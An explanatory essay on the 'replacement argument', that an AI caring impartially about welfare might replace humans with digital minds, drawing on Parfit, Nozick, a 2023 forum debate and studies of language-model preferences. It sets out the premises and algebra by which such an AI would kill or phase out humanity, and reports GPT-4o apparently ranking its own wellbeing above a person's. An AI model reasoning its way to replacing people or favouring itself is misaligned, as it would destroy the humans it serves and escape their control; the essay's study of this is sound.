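# Would an AI that cares about all welfare replace humans with more efficient minds?

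## The argument and what it assumes

The replacement argument, from moral philosophy and AI safety, is that a benevolent AI might phase out or kill human beings and give the resources they live on to other minds that would get more good out of those resources. Unlike many accounts of AI catastrophe, it starts with an AI that cares about people.

Suppose that engineers train a powerful AI on a vast body of human writing, and that it picks up some real concern for people along the way, so that it wants them to live well and not suffer. It later examines this concern, much as a reflective person might, and the concern seems to be for anyone whose life can go well or badly, whether or not they have human DNA. The AI then considers how much welfare could be supported in another form by the energy and matter that keep some eight billion humans alive. If the answer is far more, then the concern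 that began with people gives the AI a reason not to keep them.

The argument rests on six premises:

1. The AI has some care for humans.
2. Reflection turns this care into impartial concern for welfare, wherever it occurs.
3. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and are capable of welfare, yield more welfare per unit of resources than humans do.
4. The welfare of different beings adds up, and more is better.
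5. Nothing forbids removing those who already exist.
6. No competing value reserves humans a share.

It follows that the AI will replace humans with digital minds if it has the power to do so and humans are no longer useful to it as a means to something else. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians at AI companies, makes much of the same argument in a few paragraphs, but the premises are easier to test when stated separately.

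### Welfare and how to count it

Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being, as distinct from how useful or admirable the being is. Accounts of welfare fall into three families, which Stroppa calls mental state, preference satisfaction and objective list theories in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, a paper on how to rank possible populations. Suppose a retired teacher is happy because she believes her old pupils are fond of her, but they actually laugh at her behind her back. On a mental state theory, such as the well-known hedonist view that welfare is pleasure minus pain, the mockery does not make her life go worse, because she never feels it. On a preference theory, her life goes worse because she wanted real affection and did not get it. On an objective list theory, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whatever she feels or wants, so the missing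 friendship would be a loss even if she had never cared about having friends.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that burns its paw feels pain, while a thermostat registers heat but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. If welfare consists in pleasure, a data centre full of programs without sentience adds nothing to the world's welfare, even if their output sounds happy. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, it is less closely tied to sentience. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that one can ascribe preferences to a machine as a convenient way to explain its behaviour, without settling whether it is conscious. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen sketches an argument from the premise that anything one can harm or benefit deserves some moral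 concern. He does not quite accept it in its barest form, but it shows why the focus on consciousness is open to dispute.

Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the beings in it. A welfarist can regret the death of a language because its last speakers are lonely, or because their grandchildren will miss its poems, but not for the sake of the language itself. Likewise, if only welfare counts, the end of humanity is bad exactly to the extent that it leaves the world with less welfare.

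Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal welfare, whoever has it. An impartial doctor with one dose of painkiller and two patients gives it to the one it will help more, even if the other is her cousin. A stronger form of impartiality also ignores whether the being already exists. Suppose a sum of money could either give a living patient ten more good years or create a new person who would have eighty. The doctor's rule is compatible with saying that the patient has a claim on the money and that a person who does not exist has none. Under the stronger form, the money should go to creating the new person, because eighty good years outweigh ten. The argument needs the stronger form in Premise 2 because most of the digital minds in question do not exist when the AI makes its decision.

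Aggregation combines the welfare of many lives into one measure of how good an outcome is, and the simplest method is addition. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates adding welfare with two imagined populations. Population B has twice as many people as population A, and each life in B is more than half as good as each life in A, so B has the larger total. For example, ten billion people at 10 units of welfare each make 100 billion units, while twenty billion people at 6 units each make 120 billion.

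Parfit called the rule that favours B the Impersonal Total Principle, and later argued against it. The principle is part of axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others, and does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do. Parfit's example of this sense of "better" is that it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not occurred, although nobody chose it. Total utilitarianism adds that the right act is the one that yields the largest sum of welfare.

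### How the premises combine

A little algebra shows why addition leads to complete replacement rather than to a world with mostly digital minds and some people. Let *R* be the total stock of resources and *x* the part that supports humans. Let *h* be the welfare that a unit of resources yields when it supports humans, and *d* the welfare it yields when it supports digital minds. Total welfare is then

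*W* = *hx* + *d*(*R* − *x*) = *dR* − (*d* − *h*)*x*.

If *d* is larger than *h*, every unit that moves from humans to digital minds raises the total by *d* − *h*, so the total is highest when *x* is zero and humans get nothing. This is true whether the digital minds' advantage is one per cent or a thousandfold. The formula assumes that the last unit yields as much as the first, which is fair if a second data centre full of happy minds adds as much welfare as the first one did.

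Each of the six premises is necessary. Without premise 1, the AI has no concern for welfare to reflect on. It may still kill people, but for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare. Without premise 2, the AI still cares about the particular people who prompted its concern, who exist and have wishes of their own. A nurse who wants her patients to recover would not want to swap them for healthier ones. In the discussion beneath Nate Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano attributes this kind of care to humans. He writes that people care a little about actual cows getting what the cows want, which is different from a taste for "highly optimized cow-shaped objects".

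Premise 3 is the inequality between *d* and *h*. Reverse it, and the same arithmetic hands everything to humans.

Premise 4 fails for anyone who refuses to add across different kinds of being. Another participant in that discussion loathes factory farming, and would spend a large fraction of their own resources to end it, yet would not trade one happy human for an infinity of happy chickens. An AI that gave humans the same standing over digital minds would have no reason to consult the formula at all. (Other ways of combining welfare can also favour replacement, but an argument from one of those is a different argument.)

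Premise 5 shifts the subject from outcomes to acts. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and these often include taking other people's possessions. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on the same theories, giving away everything one owns is generous but optional. An AI that accepted such a theory could agree that a world of digital minds would be better and still leave people and their property alone.

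Premise 6 concerns the AI's other values, which might include keeping promises or the survival of the species that built it. In the algebra, such a value is an extra term that grows with *x*. If the term rises steeply over the first few units that humans receive and then levels off, the best *x* is small but above zero.

If one premise fails, the conclusion is unsupported but not shown to be false, because an AI could still get rid of people for reasons not on the list.

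### The utility monster and its descendants

Philosophers knew the structure of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice by others than they lose. Utilitarianism appears to require everyone else to give up everything to it. Nozick thought this unacceptable and counted it as an objection to the theory.

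Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine the monster. If billions of people live on starvation rations while it takes the remaining resources, a small fraction of its wealth would relieve a great deal of misery. For total welfare to be higher despite that misery, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as any life we know. Parfit called this a deep impossibility because it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including those of human nature. He thought a utilitarian could add that such a being would be god-like, and that our belief in our right to equality with it might begin to waver in its presence. He granted this reply some force, but he also held that even a deeply impossible case can partly test a moral principle.

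Parfit's more lasting contribution was to notice that a large enough population can have the same effect as Nozick's utility monster. In his example, everyone in an enormous population, Z, has a life barely worth living. If there are enough of them, their total welfare exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called Z "another Utility Monster", and this one is easy to understand because we can picture a single drab life and then suppose that there are very many. He thought that finite resources would prevent anyone from facing a real choice between Z and the smaller, happier population, but he considered this obstacle merely technical. Shulman and Bostrom think a related choice could arise in practice, involving what they call super-beneficiaries, beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into their own welfare. These beings could be numerous, as in Parfit's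 case, and very happy, as in Nozick's.

Stroppa is not persuaded that numbers are much easier to imagine than intensity, since nobody can picture the population of Z either. He argues that in both cases we can grasp the general claim that no number of people, or no degree of goodness in one life, would be enough to make the outcome better. He also points out a difference between the cases that matters for replacement. In Nozick's case, the same people exist whether or not the monster gets their resources, and they suffer if it does. When we compare populations that have no members in common, it may be that nobody in either has been harmed.

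An AI that replaced living people would both change who exists, by creating digital minds, and make actual people worse off, by taking resources from humans. The distinction between these two effects also affects which defences are available. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the principle that morality concerns only existing people can give a reason not to create super-beneficiaries, but that reason no longer applies once such beings exist and have needs of their own.

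### How this AI differs from an indifferent one

An indifferent AI would see people as raw material or a possible source of trouble. Christiano put the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, but he objected to the confident prediction that an AI would care so little what happens to humans that it would use them "for atoms". He found it quite plausible that an AI would care what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with what humans themselves want. The AI in the replacement argument is one example.

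Unlike an indifferent AI, the AI of the six premises has reason to fill the universe with happy minds and to spare everyone pain on the way. It would also keep humans if they turned out to be the most efficient producers of welfare. An indifferent AI might leave humanity a place to live if it had a small amount of concern for people, enough to be worth a trillionth of its resources. Stronger impartial concern in the AI of the six premises would not help people, because that AI already gives their welfare full weight. Doubling its concern doubles both *h* and *d*, so the best *x* stays at zero. To protect people, it would have to care in a different way, about these particular people and what they want.

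Christiano expects most people who try to help others to consult them, see that they do not want to die, and try something else. He allows that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he regards this as an unusual feature of utilitarians.

### Three separate claims

The sentence "an AI that cares about welfare would replace us" can mean three different things, and people who argue about it often shift between them.

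One question is what impartial welfarism implies. Answering it means working out the theory's consequences, and the only facts about real machines that matter are those behind premise 3. Shulman and Bostrom argue that under a simple form of utilitarianism, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish, assuming everyone complies and humans are no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and instead favour a compromise in which both populations do well, partly because the moral theory might be mistaken.

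Predicting what an AI would come to value means predicting how a particular kind of training will shape a mind and how that mind will then revise itself. Being right about everything utilitarianism implies does not show that any AI will become a utilitarian, and an AI could become one even if the theory is false.

The answers to the other two questions don't settle whether the result would be good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* appeared, thinks it more likely than not that, after enough reflection, he would give no special consideration to beings merely because they were alive in 2022. But he expects that an AI's reflection would horrify him, because the AI would start from different assumptions and weigh its values differently. So he can accept that an AI might reason its way out of any attachment to existing people without accepting that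 it would have reasoned well.

Premises 4, 5 and 6 are easy to misread because each has a moral reading and a psychological one. "Nothing forbids removing those who already exist" can mean that no sound moral principle forbids it, or that the AI recognises no such principle. Only the psychological reading matters for forecasting what the AI will do. A philosopher who refutes total utilitarianism has shown that premise 4 is false as a moral claim, but not whether an AI will add up welfare. Conversely, a test in which an AI declines to sacrifice people is evidence about that AI's values, but not about whether the premises are true as moral claims.

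## How care for humans could become care for welfare in general

In Premise 2, an AI's concern for people becomes impartial concern for welfare. This shift combines three changes, though it can sound like a single step, the kind of moral growth people admire in someone who used to care only about their own village and now cares about foreigners and animals too. An AI could undergo one of these changes without the others. It could come to care about all sentient beings instead of only humans. It could start to care about beings who might exist as well as those who do. Or it could stop caring about individuals as such and care instead about the amount of welfare in the world.

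### Ten people and a thousand possible minds

Suppose an AI looks after ten people on an island whose power station produces 1,000 units of energy a day. Each person needs 100 units for food, heat and everything else, so the ten of them use all of it. The same energy could run 1,000 digital minds at one unit each, but nobody has built any. Every life on the island, human or digital, would contain 10 units of welfare. (These figures are invented, and the cheapness of digital minds is premise 3, which the example simply assumes.)

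At first the AI cares about each of the ten because they are human. Suppose it then comes to care about every sentient being, whatever that being is made of. Its behavior doesn't change, because the only sentient beings on the island are the same ten people. If there were a dog, the AI would feed it. If someone had already built a few digital minds, the AI would want to keep them running, and the people might have to turn the heating down to save power. But a mind that nobody has built is not yet anyone, so the AI has no one to help by building it. It can give a digital mind the same weight as a human and still have no reason to replace any of the people.

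Hard choices could arise if a thousand digital minds were already running and the power station could not support everyone. That would be a rationing problem, like a shortage of hospital beds. An AI that cared about everyone involved would have strong reason not to create such a shortage.

If the AI also counts beings who could exist, it has a reason to build the thousand minds, since each would have a good life and will otherwise have none. This reason need not be decisive, because an AI that compares individuals one at a time, without adding them up, would find that each possible mind has as much at stake as each person. It might then toss a coin to choose between the two groups.

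Adding up welfare breaks the tie in favor of the digital minds, because the total is 100 if the people live and 10,000 if the minds replace them. But if the AI counts only the welfare of those who already exist, the total is 100 if the ten people live and zero if they die. Such an AI might let one person go hungry if the food did more good for the other nine, but it would have no reason to create the thousand minds.

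| What the AI cares about | Does it have a reason to replace the ten people with the thousand minds? |
|---|---|
| Each existing human | No |
| Each existing sentient being | No, because the ten are the only ones |
| Each sentient being who exists or could exist | Yes, but not a decisive one |
| Total welfare of existing sentient beings | No, because the total would fall from 100 to 0 |
| Total welfare of all humans, existing or possible | No, but it might prefer twenty smaller people who need 50 units each |
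| Total welfare of all sentient beings, existing or possible | Yes, because the total would rise from 100 to 10,000 |

The example of the twenty smaller people shows that an AI could favour replacement even if it cared only about humans. The ten are expendable because the AI counts possible beings and adds up welfare. Whether it also cares about non-humans only determines what kind of being might replace them.

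Giving weight to possible beings also makes it more natural to think of welfare in amounts. The AI can get to know each of the ten and find out what she wants, but it cannot do this with a mind that does not exist. The power station could run any thousand of countless possible minds, and none has a better claim than the rest. In advance, the AI can care about little more than how many such lives there will be and how good they will be, which is close to caring about a quantity.

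### What might bring the changes about

Human writing contains many arguments for a wider circle of concern. *Cosmopolitan value*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, includes an imagined speech by people who would be fine with an intergalactic civilization of non-organic beings enjoying their daily lives in ways we wouldn't understand. The speakers insist that they want the circle to be as wide as their opponents do, and that they object to an AI that makes only paperclips because of what it would do with the universe.

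An AI trained on such writing might absorb the same attitude, although Soares thinks it would be a mistake to count on it. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that this inclusive outlook is part of what humans happened to inherit, and that a mind can be very intelligent without finding it compelling. He adds in the discussion that he would favour accelerating AI much more if he believed that AIs would naturally have such values. The island example raises the further question of whether an AI that did have them would also care about minds that nobody has made.

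The answer may depend on what kind of care the AI starts with. Christiano points out that developers train AI systems to imitate humans known to be kind, and that these systems operate among people who strongly expect them to seem kind. By his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who shares Soares's pessimism, expects the result to resemble what happened with human appetites. Evolution gave humans appetites that led them to eat well and have children, but once humans were clever enough, they invented ice cream and condoms, which satisfy the appetites without those results. An AI might similarly acquire a taste for some by-product of helping people.

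Christiano also reports that Yudkowsky traces human kindness to about ten accidents, including the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to predict what others will do. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI is very unlikely to have the same luck. Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson, that if ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds probably have their own causes of kindness. But he concedes that evolution shaped humans mostly while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

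None of this favours possible beings. An AI that learns to be kind by imitating people will mostly see kindness to those who already exist. It will have read philosophers' arguments for giving equal weight to those who might exist, but it will have read far more examples of ordinary kindness, such as letters to friends. A person can also widen their concern to other species without extending it to possible beings. The participant in the discussion who loathes factory farming likes chickens and wishes them well, but would not "bat an eyelid" at a future without any, and does not think that adding chickens could improve a perfect world. An AI with the same attitude to humans would not kill anybody, though it might not mind if people stopped having children.

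An AI could shift from caring about individuals to caring about amounts of welfare as its habits turn into goals. Shard theory, an account of how training produces values, describes a mind as a collection of "shards", each of which influences decisions in certain situations. In *ricraz's shortform*, the researcher Richard Ngo (ricraz) finds it more useful to picture a gradual spectrum from heuristics to agents, on which simple heuristics may combine into something that pursues consequentialist goals, meaning goals about how the world turns out. For example, an AI might begin with a habit of comforting people who are upset, which affects its behavior only when there is someone to comfort. If the habit develops into the goal that the world should contain as much comfort as possible, the AI can also pursue it by making new beings who are easy to comfort. But a goal about outcomes need not be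 about totals. An AI could instead have the goal that ten particular people be all right, which is also about how the world turns out but rules out replacing them.

### Habryka and Christiano on reflection

In 2023, in the discussion beneath *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Habryka and Christiano argued about how reflection would change a mind that starts out caring about existing people. The exchange began with Christiano's use of the word "kindness", which he used more narrowly than most people do, to mean caring at least a little about what existing weak agents want. He thought humans clearly have some of this, and that an AI could well have enough to make a trivial effort on our behalf, even if that meant using only a trillionth of its resources.

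Habryka did not expect kindness in this sense to withstand "cosmic levels of optimization pressure". A concept can work well in ordinary situations but stop making sense when a very powerful mind rearranges the world according to it. He compared kindness to the idea that it matters to have a continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. That idea is clear enough while everyone has one body and one set of memories, but he expected it to break down once people could copy themselves and edit their memories. He thought "kindness" would also break down when a mind applied its own principles to it and removed any bias towards the status quo. Some versions of kindness would then give almost all their consideration to minds that could exist, and he thought he would probably end up holding such a version himself.

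Habryka also guessed that an AI that kept caring about something human-like would probably take as its reference point an idealized being that suited its concern better than any actual person does. He calls this a superstimulus, after the exaggerated objects that animals sometimes prefer to the real thing, as when a bird neglects its own egg and tries to sit on an oversized plaster one. For a language model, the ideal might be a mind much better optimized than ours for producing internet text, though he stressed that this was very speculative. He would count few of these beings as human. An AI of this kind could come to prefer them to existing people without having read any utilitarian philosophy, because they would fit its idea of a human better.

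Christiano asked whether Habryka meant that people who thought for long enough would want to destroy existing agents and replace them with something better, since those agents exist only by historical accident. If so, he said, this was an empirical claim about what humans would want after long reflection and after becoming more the people they wished to be, not a claim about AI. He did not believe it, and doubted that humans would collectively stamp out 99 per cent of their kindness to existing agents for the sake of "utilitarian optimization". He also thought that most people, hearing the claim put this way, would doubt that anyone worried about AI had special expertise on human nature.

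Habryka rejected the summary because he was not predicting that everyone would reach the same view. He thought the concept could break down in thousands or maybe millions of ways, depending on a mind's culture, environment and starting assumptions about ethics, and he would not be surprised to disagree even with other humans about the result. He was very unsure where he himself would end up, which seemed to him to be evidence of this.

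He also objected to the word "utilitarian" because it suggested that he would be sacrificing kindness to some other aim. He expected that giving no special consideration to those who happen to be alive would seem kinder to him. If he fully understood the impulse that makes him want to be kind to a rat, he might find that it is not about the rats now living. He does not really know what it means for a rat to want something, and an AI might be just as unsure what it means for a human to want something.

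Christiano then offered "impartial" as a more charitable word. He regarded impartiality between existing creatures and those not yet created as one of the main characteristics of utilitarianism and very rare outside it, and he thought the same of willingness to spare nothing at all for existing creatures. The argument depends mostly on these two changes, since they are what put the ten people on the island in danger.

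Habryka thought that even the word "impartial" missed the point. He compared Christiano to a pre-modern person who finds it strange that people in the future will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped caring about gods because they came to think that "god" did not describe anything in the world well, not because they became more impartial, and they did not feel that they had abandoned any of their values. He expects words such as "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to look just as confused to a mind that understands much more than we do.

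The comparison shows how a concern can disappear without anyone deciding to care less. But people stopped making offerings to the gods because they concluded that the gods did not exist. It is hard to see what an AI could learn that would end its concern for the ten islanders in the same way. Even if it concluded that "person" is a crude category, or that what we call a preference is several different things, the islanders would still exist and would still be asking it not to kill them.

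Habryka's position also supports the replacement argument less than it first appears to. He argues that we should not trust an AI's care to survive reflection in a form we would want. Premise 2 makes a more specific claim, that this care will become impartial concern for the total amount of welfare. If kindness can fray in a million ways, such concern is only one possible result, and his argument gives no reason to think it the most likely.

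### Would a caring mind let this happen?

Three other participants doubted that reflection would lead an initially kind mind to replace people. Ngo objected that agents have some control over their own reflection, and won't go through with changing themselves if they can predict that the result would horrify them. An AI that felt anything like kindness before it began reflecting would try to steer towards something still recognizably kind. Ngo saw no good argument for being very confident that AIs would have no kindness at all at that stage.

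Habryka replied that he expects to be horrified, as an outsider, by an AI's process of reflection, but that the AI going through it need not be. He said this already happens between humans. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, sincerely endorse hedonic utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize pleasure and minimize pain. Habryka finds the thinking that led them to this view deeply horrifying, but they evidently did not, or they would have stopped.

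Both of them could be right. If the AI on the island already distinguishes between caring about these ten people and caring that happy minds exist, it will see any line of thought that ends with the ten dead as a threat to something it values, and Ngo's mechanism will protect them. But if it has never had to make that distinction, because looking after the people has always been the best way to have happy minds on the island, it won't recognize the threat. It may conclude that happy minds were what it cared about all along, and feel that it now understands itself better. Ngo's reply is therefore strongest for an AI whose training included cases where the two kinds of care lead to different actions.

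Another commenter, drawing on shard theory, asked where all this heavy optimization would come from. The commenter argued that an AI's own preferences direct its efforts, and that an AI that prefers to respect others does not search for the most extreme thing that could count as respect. Similarly, nice people are "nicely being nice" rather than trying to be as nice as possible. Someone who enjoys having friends to dinner does not work out which guest would maximize the enjoyment and then replace his friends. If an AI's care works like this, it may never shift from caring about individuals to caring about amounts of welfare. The commenter agreed that strong optimization of an AI's concepts later in its development is a concern, but thought that different kinds of optimization would lead to different problems.

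This describes most kind people well, but it is less certain to describe an AI whose developers trained it hard to get results. Ngo's picture of heuristics combining into agents allows for a mind that starts out kind in this way and gradually becomes more systematic, but also for one that never does.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, addressed Christiano's empirical question. He read Habryka as implying that most humans would, on reflection, prefer to use resources for something other than keeping humans alive, and he found this implausible. He could imagine wanting to "wink out" existing copies of himself to free resources for something better, but partly because he would agree to it now. He thought he would probably want to keep alive any humans who preferred not to die, and that most or many humans or aliens would feel the same about existing humans or aliens, even if they gained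 nothing by it. He also expected many of them to make trades or binding commitments before they finished reflecting. He considered this unwise, but such deals can keep a preference influential even if later reflection would have removed it.

Greenblatt is willing to end copies of himself, so he does not think existence is sacred. The deciding question in his example is whether the being who would disappear agrees. Habryka replied that Greenblatt had misunderstood him. He said that caring about the preferences of others involves many messy details, and that Greenblatt did not yet know how he himself would care about them after a lot of reflection. Habryka expected Greenblatt to endorse whatever view he reached himself, but probably not the views that an AI or many other humans would reach.

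The participants had little evidence and were mostly reporting what they expected of themselves and of people they knew. No human has ever reflected for as long, or with as much power to change their own mind, as in the argument's scenario. The hedonic utilitarians Habryka mentioned show that some humans reason their way to very impartial views, but Christiano can reply that most thoughtful people have not joined them. Habryka found it plausible that an AI at roughly human level would care about existing beings but thought it unlikely overall, so his main disagreement with the replacement argument may be over its first premise.

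### Respecting wishes and producing welfare

This dispute rests on a difference between two ways of caring about someone. Suppose an old woman lives alone in a draughty farmhouse, and her son is sure she would be happier in a warm flat near the shops. She has thought about it and wants to stay. If he cares only about her welfare, her refusal is one piece of evidence, perhaps a weak one, about what would make her happy. If he respects her wishes, her refusal is itself a reason to leave her where she is, even if she would be happier in the flat.

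In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this kind of respect central to what he calls niceness. He describes niceness as responding directly to the preferences of the agents one is dealing with. In his view, if aliens do not want to be killed, that alone is a reason not to kill them. Carlsmith calls this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning it always counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it.

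This way of caring gives existing people a say that merely possible beings do not have. The ten islanders can tell the AI that they want to live. The thousand minds do not exist, so if the AI never builds them, it will not have gone against anyone's wishes. An AI that respects wishes therefore treats the two groups differently without needing a separate rule in favour of those who already exist. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* made much the same point about kindness, writing that in the relevant sense it is directed at things that already exist, because they exist, and that filling part of the universe with newly created objects of kindness is something different.

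The distinction holds whether welfare is pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. An AI that tried to produce as many satisfied preferences as possible would have a reason to create beings who want very little, or to change what people want until it was easy to provide. If it persuaded the old woman to love the flat, it would increase the number of satisfied preferences, but it would hardly have respected the preference she already had.

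Soares doubts that humans care about others in this respectful way as much as Christiano believes. He might spend five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could give them what they want in a way that eventually led to their "learning the meaning of friendship". He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilization, they would try to teach it about friendship too, instead of granting its wishes or leaving it alone. He calls Christiano's kind of care "pseudokindness", and thinks it has so many versions that an AI would be unlikely to have the one we would want.

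He also points out how much an AI would have to decide before it could act on people's wishes. It could grant whatever they asked for, but then only the most careful people would survive. It could aim for what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Soares and others call extrapolated volition, but there are many ways to work that out. It would also have to decide whether to let a baby grow up.

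Christiano thinks this makes helping someone sound much harder than it is. He imagines a weaker species discussing the arrival of humans who care about it slightly and have no reason to kill it. One member hopes the humans will let them get on with their lives. Another is certain the humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look, and will transform it in a way that is about as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first is more reasonable. People who try to respect others' wishes usually have some idea of autonomy and self-determination, and they do not need a full theory of what someone would want on reflection to avoid killing them.

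Soares worried less about help that the creatures obviously hate than about a series of changes that they agree to one by one but that ends somewhere they would never have chosen. He compared this to letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time. Another participant asked why humans who were afraid of ruining the aliens could not just leave them alone. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested something similar as a first approximation, which was to let the weaker beings continue in their own environment with some allocation of computing power and not interfere. He thought the language of preferences and optimization was wrong for this because it leads an agent to look for ways to intervene, when the goal is to offer people acceptable options without manipulating them.

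By the end, Soares gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI with odd values would keep existing humans and warp them to its liking instead of killing them. That would still be a terrible outcome, but different from replacement.

Whether an AI would replace humans depends less on exactly how it respects their wishes than Soares's examples suggest. It may be unclear whether an AI should follow what the islanders say, what they do or what they would want after years of thought, but nearly all of them want to live on any of these readings. One commenter argued that the human wish not to die is so simple and deeply ingrained that almost any measure of what we want should detect it. Respecting wishes does less to prevent a slower replacement, in which an AI lets everyone alive today have a long and happy life but ensures that they are the last generation. People's wishes would count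 against this too, since many want children and grandchildren, and many care what happens to humanity after they are gone. But an AI that respected only people's wishes about their own lives could phase humanity out without violating any of those wishes.

An AI might also be attached to humans in particular, as people are to their friends, or feel that it owes something to those who made it, rather than respecting wishes or caring about welfare in general. Most people would not exchange a friend for a stranger who was better company, and they do not usually consider this a bias they should correct. This loyalty is compatible with caring about strangers, since someone can believe that a person's birthplace is morally irrelevant and still put their own children first. On the island, an AI with this loyalty could agree that a thousand digital minds would have good lives and still decline to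 build them because it is loyal to the ten people. It is hard to know how far the loyalty would extend. An AI that felt bound to its developers, or to the people it had spoken with, might not feel bound to the several billion others.

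## What language models and people say when asked to weigh minds

Habryka, Christiano and the others were guessing what an AI would come to value. Researchers can also offer existing language models choices between outcomes and look for a pattern in their answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and reported that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This finding comes from a statistical analysis of many one-letter answers, and it is weaker evidence for the replacement argument than it sounds.

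### How one-letter answers become exchange rates

Each question described two states of the world and asked which the model would prefer. These states included the model receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and some AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Because its answers could vary, the researchers asked each question ten times. They also swapped the options in case the model favoured whichever came first. They used the answers to estimate the probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

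The main list had 500 outcomes, which make almost 125,000 pairs. The researchers asked about only some of these, concentrating on close calls, and fitted a scale to the answers. The scale gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for wavering. The probability that the model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is then

*P* = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If they are 1 apart and each variance is one half, it is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

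"Utility" here measures how strongly a model favours an outcome, for whatever reason. It is not the same as welfare, since a model that cared only about kayaks would have utilities too. The scale works only if the model's choices are fairly consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea cannot rank the three drinks. In the largest models, the chance of finding such a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 per cent.

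To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes that differed in number, such as more or fewer lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in another. In an invented example, if the utility curve is ln *N* + 2 for country X and ln *N* for country Y, one life in X has a utility of 2, the same as *e*², or about 7.4, lives in Y.

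By this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also compared the wellbeing of particular individuals in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. GPT-4o's own QALYs ranked above those of a middle-class American. Another AI agent's QALYs ranked above those of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin, but below those of the other eight people in the comparison, including the middle-class American.

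### Favouritism and impartiality

If GPT-4o were impartial, all these rates would be close to one. A QALY is already a rough unit of welfare, so an impartial AI would not care whether it went to Beyoncé, Putin or a computer program. Taken at face value, the results show favouritism, including some towards GPT-4o itself. An AI that favoured itself might well take resources from people out of selfishness, but the replacement argument is about an AI that isn't selfish. An AI with a rate of exactly one between humans and digital minds could still want to replace people, because it might be able to run thousands of digital minds on the resources one human needs.

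The fitted curve is logarithmic, which is also a problem for the argument. Someone who adds up welfare thinks saving 2,000 similar lives is twice as good as saving 1,000, which gives a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 adds only as much utility as going from one life to two. Suppose an AI had one such curve for humans and another for digital minds, and divided its resources to maximize their sum. If the curves were equally steep, it would give half its resources to each group, however few resources each digital mind needed. The experiment did not measure utilities for mixed populations, so this example does not predict what GPT-4o would do. But a model that really valued lives this way would not be adding them up as Premise 4 requires.

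Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. More capable models tended to rate outcomes lower if they gave an AI coercive power (power that depends on physical force), though there were exceptions. This is mildly reassuring, since replacing people against their will would presumably take force. But many models had a moderate preference for outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied. That preference could lead to a world full of AIs whether or not any of them had good lives.

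### Wording, order and the option of a tie

The questions about countries had no option for valuing two lives equally. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this explained the ranking. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders and three times each, on two rating scales. The four-point scale forced a preference for one country, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. The five-point scale added a midpoint for no preference. GPT-4o chose it every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

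Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's answers depend largely on how the question is asked. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those of Mazeika and colleagues. But a preference that disappears when a tie is allowed seems unlikely to make an AI sacrifice ten people for one. Still, a tactful person with a mild prejudice would also say "no preference", and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly.

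The researchers argue that forced choices can register a tie if each pair is presented in both orders and the results are averaged. On close calls, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" whatever the options were, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". A model that always picks "A" chooses a given outcome every time in one order and never in the other, which averages to 50 per cent. Treating this habit as indifference made the fitted scales considerably more accurate. So if GPT-4o had been completely indifferent between nationalities, its choices should have averaged 50 per cent, but they showed at least a slight lean.

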